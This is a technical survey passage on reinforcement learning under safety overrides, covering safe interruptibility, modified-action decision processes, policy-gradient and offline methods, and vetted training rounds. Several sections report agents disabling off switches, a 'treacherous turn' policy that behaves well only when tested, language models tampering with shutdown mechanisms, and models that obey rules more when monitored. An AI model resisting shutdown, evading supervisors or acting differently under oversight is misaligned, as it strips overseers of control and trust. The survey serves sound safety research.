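In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), the policy chooses both a control input and how long to hold it before the next measurement. Longer intervals reduce communication but leave more time for problems to develop. If a short prediction puts the system outside its limits, the executor substitutes a standard stabilising controller at the shortest interval. The policy observes a flag showing whether this happened on the previous step and receives a penalty of 100 for each override.

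SAC policies trained this way finished with no overrides on an inverted pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone. PPO failed on the pendulum at every setting. It either settled on the shortest interval or kept being overridden by the executor, and its best average interval was about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 for an off-policy method. Haroon and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to how rare the large penalties are. An off-policy method can store a heavily penalized override and learn from it many times, whereas PPO soon discards it.

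Hamilton and colleagues found the opposite, with their PPO agents gaining more from a filter than their SAC agents did. The two studies used different tasks and different penalties, 100 in one and between 0.001 and 1 in the other. Neither result supports a general rule about which family of methods suits an executor better.

When Haroon and colleagues disabled both the override and its penalty, average intervals were 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter. Because both changed together, the comparison cannot show which had helped. A test with altered equipment shows more about how much a policy depends on the override. The best policy for the pole on a cart normally triggered an override on 0.04% of steps. When the researchers reduced the mass by 30%, the rate rose to about 14%, and the executor kept every episode safe. Counting overrides only under normal conditions would not have revealed this dependence.

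*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a system for humanoid robots, does not penalize overrides. A task policy proposes movements, and a neural network filter corrects them to keep every part of the robot out of areas where people may be. PPO credits the task policy's proposals with the returns from the corrected movements. The filter learns separately from a store of past experience that includes unsafe moments, using a model that predicts the worst harm an action could lead to. Sometimes a backup policy takes control to collect data for that model. This data goes into the store but never into the PPO updates, because the task policy did not propose the actions.

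Zhang and colleagues found that the task policy performed much better when it was trained through the filter. In a task where a simulated car has to circle quickly within limits, this policy had an average return of 19.20 and was safe in 100% of episodes, compared with 8.96 and 98.4% for a policy trained without exposure to the filter's effects. A new task policy trained through an already finished filter reached 18.46, so the filter did not depend on the policy it had been trained with.

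With the filter, a simulated humanoid that had to walk near protected areas stayed out of them in 99.95% of trials and kept 97% of the unfiltered policy's return. When the researchers also gave it a hard push at the start, it stayed clear in 85% of trials, compared with 22% for the unfiltered policy. It often stayed clear by giving up its balance and falling away from the protected area. A demonstration on a real robot showed the same behaviour, but without measured rates. The filter is a learned approximation and has no formal guarantee.

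The task policy receives no signal for being overridden, so little in training pushes it to propose safe movements where the correction is good enough. Zhang and colleagues accept this and keep the filter in place after training. They do not report how their task policy behaves without the filter.

### When dependence matters

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that a policy's dependence on the filter is no problem if the filter stays in use. This is right for a filter that works, because the policy and the filter form one system and the policy doesn't need to be safe on its own. Penalising overrides is then worthwhile only if it makes learning faster or behaviour smoother. Dependence becomes a problem only if somebody may remove the filter, or if it may change or fail.

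The simplest case is when the filter is removed, because nothing then stops the policy's unsafe proposals, as with the vehicle that coasts into the wall. Designers who expect to remove a filter should first test the policy without it in a simulator and count violations as well as successes.

Changing which action the executor substitutes can hurt performance even when the new executor is just as safe. Suppose the delivery robot always proposes the shortcut because its executor then sends it the long way. If an update makes the executor hold the robot in place instead, the robot stops delivering until it learns to propose the long way itself. The environment can also change while the executor stays the same, as it did for the lighter cart, and a policy that had almost stopped needing overrides may suddenly need them often.

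An executor's failures matter most when it is supposed to stay in place, because the number of harmful actions is the number of unsafe proposals multiplied by the miss rate. If an executor misses 1% of shortcuts, a robot that proposes the shortcut on every trip will cross the playground about ten times in 1,000 trips. A robot that proposes it once in 1,000 trips will cross about once in 100,000 trips, on average.

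## How different learning rules react to being overridden

The actions a policy keeps proposing depend on the learning rule as well as on the records. With the same executor and the same overrides, one rule may produce a policy that keeps proposing the blocked action as if the executor had never blocked it. Another may produce a policy that plans to avoid being overridden, for example by choosing streets where the executor has no camera. A policy can also end up behaving well only in the situations that the executor checks. For small problems, theorists have worked out which rules lead to which result.

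### Interruptions that should not change the lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns 0. If each job counts as one step, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, and the robot does better by staying indoors. The interruptions have changed the task, even though the designers still want the robot to fetch boxes.

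Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. A function I gives the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, and a substitute policy π_INT chooses the actions during it. A number θ between 0 and 1 scales the probability that the interruption takes effect. At each step, the probability of each action is

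θI · π_INT + (1 − θI) · π

where π is the policy under training. The learner is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and π_INT, θ can rise towards 1 over time while π still becomes optimal in a particular sense. If the interruptions stopped for good at some late step, π would do almost as well from there as the best policy for the task without interruptions. In the warehouse, a robot that people have carried in from the rain for years must still go out for boxes.

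Overriding a Q-learning agent's actions affects how often each value estimate changes, but not the value it approaches. The update uses the reward for the executed action and the value of the best next action, and neither depends on who chose the executed action.

Sarsa lacks the property because its update uses the next action carried out, which may come from π_INT. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the learner can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move on for a reward of 1. In the second state, it can earn 1 again, but an interruption there forces an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving on is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur on at least half the visits to the second state, moving on is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

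*Safe Sarsa* fixes this by drawing the next action in the update from the policy under training, even if the executor carried out a different one. Its estimates then converge to the same values as Q-learning's.

The proofs need θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, to stay below 1 at every step, because the learner must keep trying every action. In one schedule that works, the exploration rate and the chance that an interruption fails both shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state. With two actions, an action that the learner tries only when exploring is carried out on visit n with probability 1/(2n). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the learner carries out the action infinitely often, but increasingly rarely. It is expected to do so about five times in the first 10,000 visits, by which time 99% of interruptions take effect.

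Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version for an idealised learner that can handle every deterministic computable environment. No computer could run this learner, and its loss disappears only on average over time. They offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a sufficiently intelligent learner would have to resist being shut down.

Ignoring interruptions is the right goal only if the policy people would get without them is the one they want. Orseau and Armstrong assume this by taking the reward function to be correct. They also leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem. A robot that is switched off every night at two o'clock should finish or secure its work beforehand, which it can't do if it has learned nothing about the schedule.

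### Adding the executor to the decision process

Langlois and Everitt's *modified-action Markov decision process* covers a wider range of overrides. It adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the usual five items, which gives the probability that action a reaches the environment in state s when the policy is π. In an ordinary decision process, this probability is π(a | s). If the delivery robot proposes the shortcut with probability 0.5, the long way with 0.4 and waiting with 0.1, and the executor replaces every shortcut with waiting, the probabilities under P_A are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The proposed probabilities are called the virtual policy, and the resulting ones are called the empirical policy.

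Because P_A depends on the whole policy, the executor can do more than check one proposal at a time. Before letting the policy act, the executor can run it in a simulator or, if it is a neural network, examine its internal activity.

Langlois and Everitt describe two ways training may favour policies that escape overrides. With an *adversarial state incentive*, training favours policies that move to states where the executor interferes less, by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, training favours policies that avoid an override at the current step. They may do this by looking harmless to an inspector or by not proposing actions that the executor blocks. Designers usually want the robot to stop proposing the shortcut, so "adversarial" is a harsh word for some of this behaviour.

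Which of these incentives can arise depends on the learning rule's objective. Four common objectives give the same result in an ordinary decision process but different results when an executor modifies actions.

| Objective | Method | Resulting policy | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | The best one given the executor | Yes | Yes |
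| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The best one if there were no overrides | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | The best one if there were no overrides | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | One that allows for later overrides but not the present one | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and move towards those with the highest total reward. They use no information about states or actions, so they favour any change that raises total reward, including one that lets the policy escape an override. If the search succeeds, it has by definition found the best policy for the environment and executor together.

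Q-learning aims at values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)]

P_A does not appear in the equation, so the equation and its solution are the same as for the environment without an executor. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning from interruptions to any override, including those that depend on the whole policy.

The other two objectives replace the maximum with the value of a next action. Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, draws that action from the policy, so P_A again drops out and the solution is the same as for Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the executor carried out, so the value of a state includes the overrides that follow from it. But it compares its possible current actions as if each one will take effect, and picks the one with the highest value. It therefore avoids states where overrides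 lower the reward, but doesn't change its current proposal to prevent an override.

Whether a learning rule adapts to overrides depends on whether the executor's choices enter its update target. Researchers had earlier suggested that off-policy methods ignore overrides and on-policy methods adapt to them, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores them.

Empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which no policy is consistent with its own values. It has three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and returns the learner to the same choice. If the policy is certain to choose action 3, the executor substitutes action 2. Otherwise it does not intervene. As long as the policy might choose another action, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the policy should choose it every time.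 Once it does, the executor intervenes at the next choice, the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the policy should switch to action 1.

Other learners besides Sarsa have this problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to the policy itself, such as one where the executor inspects the policy. The paper proves that a learner based on action values can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one that chooses only actions that are best given how the environment responds to that policy. A ratifiable policy always exists in the paper's setting, but the paper also identifies some that the learner normally cannot converge to.

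*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this as a reason to evaluate policies more directly instead of only learning action values. That approach has a drawback when the environment includes an overseer, because searching directly for the policy with the highest reward is what allows both adversarial incentives.

### A supervisor that simulates the policy

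Langlois and Everitt tested four learning rules on a task whose reward has a flaw. The learner first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit the flaw. In the simulation, the reward is 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. The reward for aborting is −3.

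A supervisor intervenes only in the real task. When the learner reaches that task, the supervisor runs the learner's policy in the simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the learner to abort the real task. For each learning rule, all 100 training runs produced the same policy. The expected rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
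|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The Q-learning policy reaches the real task 90% of the time and has to abort, which earns −3. Otherwise it earns 1 in the simulation, so its average reward is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Training did not correct this because the trainer assigns the −3 to aborting, so only the attempts that the supervisor allows change the value of exploiting. During training the policy picks a random action 10% of the time, so about 7% of the supervisor's simulations show no exploitation. The supervisor then allows the real action, which usually earns 3.

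Empirical Sarsa avoids the supervisor by choosing the simulation, where nobody checks, because its estimates for the real task include the forced aborts. It misses the reward of 1.8 for completing the task in both places because it doesn't account for how changing its behaviour in the simulation would affect the supervisor.

Evolution strategies find the policy that does account for this. The policy completes the simulated task, which reduces its reward by 1 on the few occasions when it really is in the simulation, and exploits the real task. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is being tested and stops when the stakes are higher.

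They argue that the policies from Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are probably preferable, even though they earn the least, because their repeated attempts reveal the flaw in the reward. This argument is persuasive if somebody reads the log of blocked attempts and fixes the reward. Otherwise, the policy achieves almost nothing under supervision and exploits the flaw as soon as supervision ends.

### The off switch and the whisky

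Two small grid worlds show what a designer gives up by choosing a learning rule that ignores overrides. In the first, the learner has to pass a cell where a supervisor may stop it permanently, unless it first detours to a button that disables the off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random move replaces the learner's choice 90% of the time.

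| | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No rule handled both a supervisor's interruptions and drunken stumbles correctly. Formally, both are executed actions that differ from the proposed ones, so a learner that ignores interruptions also ignores stumbles. A robot trained this way would leave its off switch alone, but it would also fail to learn that a certain movement damages its motors and makes later commands unreliable.

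Langlois and Everitt suggest a solution for designers who can tell stumbles from interruptions. If the trainer credits the proposed action after a stumble, the stumble becomes part of the environment's response, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. If the trainer credits the executed action after an interruption, Q-learning still ignores the off switch. This works only when the modification depends just on what the policy does in the current state, which excludes a supervisor who simulates the policy in other states.

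### What the proofs require

Like the guarantee for ordinary Q-learning, these convergence results apply only to learners that store a separate value for each state and action. Even in the small off-switch grid, individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies, probably because Langlois and Everitt used a fixed step size to speed up learning.

A more serious difficulty for safety is that the theorem requires every action to be carried out infinitely often in every state. Exploration by the policy isn't enough, because the executor can block exploratory actions too. An effective filter deliberately breaks this condition, so the theorem can't be used to predict whether the policy will keep proposing blocked actions.

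A policy can ignore overrides in the sense of the theorem only if the trainer has learned what the blocked actions would have earned. In these proofs, that information comes from the executor's failures, which become ever rarer under Orseau and Armstrong's schedule but never stop entirely. Their proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume that the learner can get from any state to any other. This assumption rules out irreversible mistakes, which are the strongest reason to have an executor.

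### Policy gradients

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search for a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. The question matters more now because developers use policy-gradient methods to train today's language models.

Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, in an environment designed so that the executor favours the actions the policy makes least likely. The three available actions have rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The three value-based rules put all their probability on the best action, so the executor rarely carried it out, and they earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies put most of their probability on the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost equally between the best and middle actions and earned −0.54. It responded to the executor but did not make good use of it. Langlois and Everitt left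 an exact account of its behaviour to future work.

With an ordinary filter, a method that credits proposed actions has the correct gradient on average, as Markgraf and colleagues noted, so it moves towards higher reward with the executor in place, as evolution strategies do. It also credits early actions with rewards later in the episode, so if disabling an off switch leads to higher rewards afterwards, the update makes disabling it more likely.

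The gradient is incomplete, however, when the executor inspects unrecorded behaviour. In the simulation task, if the trainer recorded only the learner's own episodes and not the supervisor's test runs, completing the simulated task would get no credit for persuading the supervisor. The policy would therefore learn to exploit the flaw in the simulation. The supervisor would then block it in reality, and the policy would come to choose the simulation, as empirical Sarsa did. If the trainer included the test runs in the same record and rewarded them together with the real task, the gradient would favour the disguise. Neural networks make this distinction less clear because the same weights govern behaviour in the simulation and in reality.

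Another option is to leave overridden steps out of the policy's update. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) does this with PPO for a simulated drone that must avoid other aircraft. The policy still proposes actions while a supervisor flies the drone, but the trainer sets their advantage (how much better than expected an action turned out) to zero. A second network, which estimates the value of each situation, still learns from the executed flight.

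Blanking out overridden steps removes the direct incentive to avoid an override at the current step, but not the incentive to steer away from later ones. The trainer calculates advantages over the whole flight before it blanks out those steps, so an action just before a takeover still gets credit or blame for what the supervisor did next. In this experiment, takeovers in training followed a random schedule, so the policy could not have learned to prevent them. It could learn to do so if the supervisor took over in response to danger.

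Overrides in language-model training can also supply examples to imitate. In Chen, Tao and colleagues' *MInTRL* (2026), a second model reviews a solution to a mathematics or programming problem while the policy is writing it. If it finds a mistake, it deletes everything from the faulty step onwards, writes a correction of up to 64 tokens and lets the policy continue. The trainer then rewards or penalises the whole resulting text according to whether the final answer is right. Because that text omits the deleted step, the policy isn't directly trained to avoid it, but it does learn to make the correction more likely when it leads to a right answer.

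Training usually weights text from another model by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, but these ratios multiply across tokens. If the policy gives each of 64 inserted tokens 90% of the probability that the other model gave it, the combined weight is about 0.001. Chen and colleagues therefore use a different objective, which changes each text's probability according to how far its reward exceeds the average for solutions written without help. Their method beat the best competing one by up to 9.44 percentage points. They switch off the corrections after an initial phase because the reviewer also makes mistakes and a better policy needs it less.

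### Memory after an override

Even if the update rule ignores overrides, they still affect a policy with memory. The drone's network keeps a running summary of its observations because its view of other aircraft is patchy. During a takeover, that summary includes the results of manoeuvres the policy did not choose.

Conrad and colleagues compared pairs of simulated drone flights with the same starting conditions and random seed, interrupting one flight in each pair. After the interruption, the drone's memory held less recoverable information about its task, and collisions became more likely. To separate the effect of the altered memory from that of the drone's changed position, they also replayed the uninterrupted flight with the memory from the interrupted one. They conclude that the altered memory changes the drone's actions, which change its path and disturb its memory further.

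They then gave the policy its own previous proposal and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced that proposal, and processed this information separately from the observations. The best of three designs reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse. The comparison policy had trained with the same interruptions, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain. A policy like this recovers better when it knows it was overridden, so keeping it completely unaware of overrides is a poor goal.

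### Training a policy to avoid interventions

Some methods make avoiding overrides the objective. The only reward is −1, recorded whenever a person presses an emergency stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with a simulated lander. The supervisor stops the lander if it descends too fast near the ground. An earlier method that learns only from such stops produced a lander that stayed away from the ground altogether.

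The supervisor's stops were correct but gave too little information. If a person intervened every time the policy departed from the best action, only the best policy would avoid all interventions. When a person steps in only to prevent one particular accident, a large set of policies never triggers a stop, including many useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, among these policies, the earlier method in effect optimises a reward of zero plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

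Their alternative starts from a policy that already encodes some information about the task, and penalises departures from it. Among the policies that avoid interventions, this amounts to rewarding each action with the logarithm of its probability under the starting policy. If that policy would descend with probability 0.6 and hover with probability 0.1, descending gets a reward of about −0.5 and hovering about −2.3. The new lander completed its task. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that the exact solution never needs more intervention than the starting policy did, but it may not perform the task better.

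### Oversight-dependent behaviour in language models

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Migliarini et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading language models with access to tools tampered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. This resembles the adversarial state incentive, but observing finished models cannot show which part of their training caused the behavior.

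*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop, as system privileges the agent cannot tamper with. Orseau and Armstrong's interruption rule, by contrast, is part of the learner. An outside mechanism is harder to disable, but training can still favour places or times with less oversight.

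In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied how a difference between supervised and unsupervised behaviour can grow during training. They gave a language model several traits, including a goal of helping as many users as possible and a habit of following rules only because of their consequences. They then rewarded it for obeying business rules that made it less helpful, such as recommending a more expensive plan than the customer needed. In every training episode, the model could find out that it was being monitored.

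Before this training, the model obeyed the rules more often when monitored than when not, by 1 to 18 percentage points depending on the task. Afterwards the gap was 43 to 95 points. A comparison model without the traits, given the same training, showed no gap in two of the three tasks. It showed some gap in the third, but this did not come from reasoning about oversight. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the combination of the traits and reinforcement learning.

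Unlike in the task with the simulating supervisor, the reward did not favour the disguise. Always obeying and obeying only under monitoring earned the same reward, so the model's existing traits determined which it learned. Similarly, when an executor is visibly present throughout training, the records cannot show whether a policy has stopped proposing the shortcut altogether or only while the executor is there.

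## Learning only from records of what another party did

A designer can train the policy on a log of another party's decisions, without letting it interact with the environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines this method as learning from a fixed set of records, with no further interaction. One of its examples is medicine, where hospitals would not let a partly trained policy treat patients but already have records of what doctors did and what happened next. The policy has no executor to evade, but the trainer must estimate the results of actions that the other party rarely or never took.

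### Why plain averages mislead

Suppose a dispatcher sends out 1,000 deliveries, 90% of them by route A and 10% by route B. Half go out in dry weather and half in wet weather.

| | Sent by A | On time | Sent by B | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 410 | 80% | 90 | 70% |
| Wet | 490 | 40% | 10 | 30% |
| All | 900 | 58% | 100 | 66% |

Route A is better by 10 percentage points in either weather. Route B has the better overall average only because the dispatcher rarely uses it in wet weather. A trainer that compared the two averages would send every delivery by Route B, and the share of deliveries on time would fall from 59% to 50%.

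*Importance weighting* corrects for the dispatcher's habits. It multiplies the reward in each record by

w = π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

where π is the new policy and π_b is the behaviour policy, here the dispatcher's. The average of these weighted rewards estimates what π would earn. Action a appears in the log with probability π_b(a | s), which cancels the denominator and leaves each reward counted as often as π would produce it.

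For the policy "always B", every record of A has weight 0. The dispatcher chose B for 18% of dry deliveries and 2% of wet ones, so the weights for B are 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6 and 1/0.02 = 50. Of the deliveries by B, 63 dry and 3 wet ones were on time, so the estimate is (63/0.18 + 3/0.02)/1,000 = 0.5, which is correct.

The estimate is correct on average, but it depends on few records. Even if the dispatcher chose B at random 10% of the time in all weather, the estimate for "always B" would use only about 100 of 1,000 records, each with a weight of 10. If half of B's deliveries are on time, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 deliveries that all went by B. In the log above, one more on-time delivery by B in wet weather would raise the estimate by 5 points.

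The log must also contain whatever influenced both the choice and the result. If it omitted the weather, the trainer would give every B record a weight of 10 and get 66% again.

Finally, the *overlap* condition requires that the behaviour policy sometimes take each action that the new policy might take in the same situation. If the dispatcher never used B in the wet, the formula would have no records of B in the wet to weight. It would in effect count every wet delivery as late and return about 35%, without warning. An executor that always blocks an action leaves the same kind of gap in the log.

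### Ten decisions in a row

When decisions affect one another, the weight of a whole sequence is the product of the weights at each step. If the dispatcher picks B at random 10% of the time, about one in 10¹⁰ ten-step sequences will be all B's. A log of 1,000 such sequences would almost certainly contain none, and therefore no direct evidence about the policy "always B".

Evaluating a small change to the operator's behavior takes much less logged data than evaluating a large one. For a policy that picks B 20% of the time, the average squared weight is 0.2²/0.1 + 0.8²/0.9 ≈ 1.11 per step, or 2.9 over ten steps. For a policy that picks B 90% of the time, the figures are 8.1 and about 1.2 billion. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proves that the variance grows exponentially in this second case, where the new policy reverses the old one's probabilities.

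Two refinements help a little. A reward at step 3 needs only the weights of the first three steps, and dividing by the sum of the weights reduces the noise but adds some bias. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that, even with both refinements, the number of sequences needed can double with each extra step.

### Combining weights with a model

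A trainer can also fit a model that predicts the reward from the situation and the action, and average its predictions for the actions the new policy would choose. This estimate has little noise, but a model fitted mostly to records of A may be wrong about B. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two approaches. For a policy that always picks one action π(s) in each situation, their *doubly robust* estimate is the average over all records of

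r̂(s, π(s)) + w ( r − r̂(s, a) )

where r̂ is the model's prediction. The first term is the model's estimate for the new policy's action. The second corrects it with the model's observed error wherever the log contains that action.

The bias of the doubly robust estimate is the model's error multiplied by the relative error in the assumed probability, so it is zero if either the model or the probability is exactly right. Suppose the true value of B is 0.5, the model predicts 0.6, and the trainer believes the dispatcher chose B 10% of the time when it actually chose B 8% of the time. The model alone is wrong by 0.1. Weighting alone gives 0.5 × 0.08/0.10 = 0.4, which is also wrong by 0.1. The doubly robust estimate is 0.6 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.52, which is wrong by only 0.02.

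With the correct probability of 10% and the same imperfect model, the standard error over 1,000 records also falls, from 6.9 to 5.1 points. It can't fall much further because B still has only about 100 records. Dudík and colleagues tested the estimates on nine classification datasets, revealing the score of only one randomly chosen label for each example. The model alone had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimate was less noisy than weighting alone.

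Where overlap fails completely, the correction never applies, and the doubly robust estimate is simply the model's guess.

### Why value learning overrates untried actions

Evaluating a given policy is easier than finding a better one, because a search favours policies whose values happen to be overestimated from the data. When a neural network estimates the values of actions missing from the log, the maximum in the Q-learning update tends to select estimates that are too high. As with a shortcut that the executor always blocks, no record corrects the error, and later updates spread it to the values of earlier states.

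*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows that the problem arises even with a single decision. Suppose nine actions have a true value of 0 and 100 records each, while a tenth has a true value of −0.5 and one record. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the tenth action will have the highest average in about a quarter of such logs, because it needs only one lucky result.

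*Pessimistic* methods subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value, with a larger penalty for actions with less data. If the penalty is 2/√N, where N is the number of records of that action, the tenth action loses 2 points and the others lose 0.2. The trainer then picks the tenth action in fewer than 1% of logs. Other methods directly keep the policy close to what the behaviour policy did.

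Jin and colleagues prove that whenever the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The log therefore only has to cover good behaviour well. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they also prove that no method can do much better.

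The guarantee is weak if the operator never did what the best policy would do, and the pessimistic policy may then stay close to what the operator usually did. Learners tied to a mentor have much the same limit. Pessimism also penalises actions that are rare in the log, whether or not they are harmful. If the operator often took a shortcut with a side effect that the reward omits, the log has plenty of data on the shortcut, so the penalty is small.

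More data does not always help with long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that many standard offline methods scaled poorly on complex tasks, even with billion-scale datasets, because each value estimate builds on another and the errors accumulate. Methods that shortened this chain of estimates, for instance by adding up several logged rewards before relying on an estimate, did better. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can discard information that no algorithm can recover.

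Adding up logged rewards also brings the operator's mistakes into the estimate. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) keeps adding them only while the next logged action looks at least as good as the best of several actions sampled from a model that imitates the operator. This method outperformed earlier ones on long benchmark tasks.

### Training in vetted rounds

A trainer that needs evidence about new actions must eventually have somebody carry them out. The executor can allow this in rounds:

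1. The trainer improves the policy using all the records so far.
2. Reviewers test the resulting policy, which no longer changes, and approve or refuse it.
3. The executor runs an approved policy for a set period and records the results.
4. The records go back to the trainer.

In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) argue for keeping the number of data-collection rounds small. Safety methods often give no guarantee when combined with neural networks, so somebody has to validate each policy before its release, and each release takes resources. They therefore count the distinct policies that collect data during training. SAC, which usually collects one sample per update, needs 100,000 to a million such policies on standard benchmarks.

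Their own method, BREMEN, needs 5 to 10 releases. After each release, it trains several models of the environment on all the data. It then copies the policy that collected the latest batch and improves the copy on experience simulated by those models, taking small steps to stay near behaviour the data cover. With 100,000 or 200,000 real steps per release, BREMEN learned to control four simulated robots, while other methods under the same limit often made hardly any progress. The experiments began with a random policy and had no reviewers, so they tested only the learning.

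With ten policies to review instead of 100,000, the executor could have a team spend a week on each. The policy under review is also the one that will run, and the trainer knows the exact probability it gives each action, which makes importance weighting easier afterwards. But approving a policy doesn't mean approving every action it takes, so the executor may still want to filter actions during the round. And if the trainer keeps altering and resubmitting policies until one passes, training can become a search for gaps in the review, as it did with the blocker in Road Runner.

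The main loss is exploration, because a policy that finds something promising or makes a mistake cannot adjust until the next release. With the same number of samples but no limit on releases, SAC learned substantially more than BREMEN. Levine and colleagues cite a result on imitation that shows why fresh data matter. If a policy errs on 0.1% of the states in an expert's log, the worst-case number of mistakes over 100 steps is about 10, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy makes more. The worst case drops to about 0.1 if the policy is equally accurate on the states it reaches itself.

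People can make up for some of the lost exploration by choosing what each round covers. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervises a robot and sets up each round's starting positions based on the failures seen so far. On three real and two simulated tasks, this improved the policy faster than spreading the same number of episodes evenly. In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) studied robots that learn from large batches of their own attempts. Learning action values from these attempts worked much better than imitating them, provided the policy then picked the best of several actions it might have taken anyway.

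### From the log to live use

Many projects now train a policy offline and then fine-tune it in the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this is "not a loophole around safety", because a policy that collects new data is controlling a live system. It recommends testing the policy in simulation or with conservative offline estimates first, and monitoring it strictly afterwards.

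Switching to online training can also undo what the policy learned offline. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, point out that value estimates learned from the log can mislead training once the policy and its data start to change. They keep the pretrained policy but train a new value network, with a short warm-up before fine-tuning begins.

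In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the original log is no longer available. Many methods keep training part of the system to imitate the data, which preserves the operator's behaviour while the operator's data are available. Once only the policy's own recent experience remains, that part starts to imitate the recent experience instead and quickly loses the operator's behaviour. Freezing it substantially improved three methods across seven groups of benchmark tasks. This loss matters to an executor because a policy approved for resembling a trusted operator may soon stop resembling that operator.

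No single method is best in every environment. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains several candidate policies offline and uses a limited number of live trials to find the one that will perform best after fine-tuning.

### Advice that people follow only sometimes

A policy can also advise a person, who then acts as the executor. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time. These overrides reduced profitability by 5.8%.

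They model the person as following the advice with probability θ at each step and an old habit otherwise. One of their examples fits a doctor who is considering a new treatment. The habitual treatment leads to a good outcome, with a return of 0.5. The new one is slightly better, at 0.55, but only with the right follow-up. The doctor has no experience with it, and habit would lead to the wrong follow-up and a lasting bad outcome. The expected return is

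0.5 − 0.95θ + θ²

With full adherence this is 0.55. At θ = 0.9 it is 0.455, which is worse than no advice, and at θ = 0.5 it is 0.275. The advice helps only if the doctor follows it more than 95% of the time. The danger is that the doctor follows the first recommendation but not the second.

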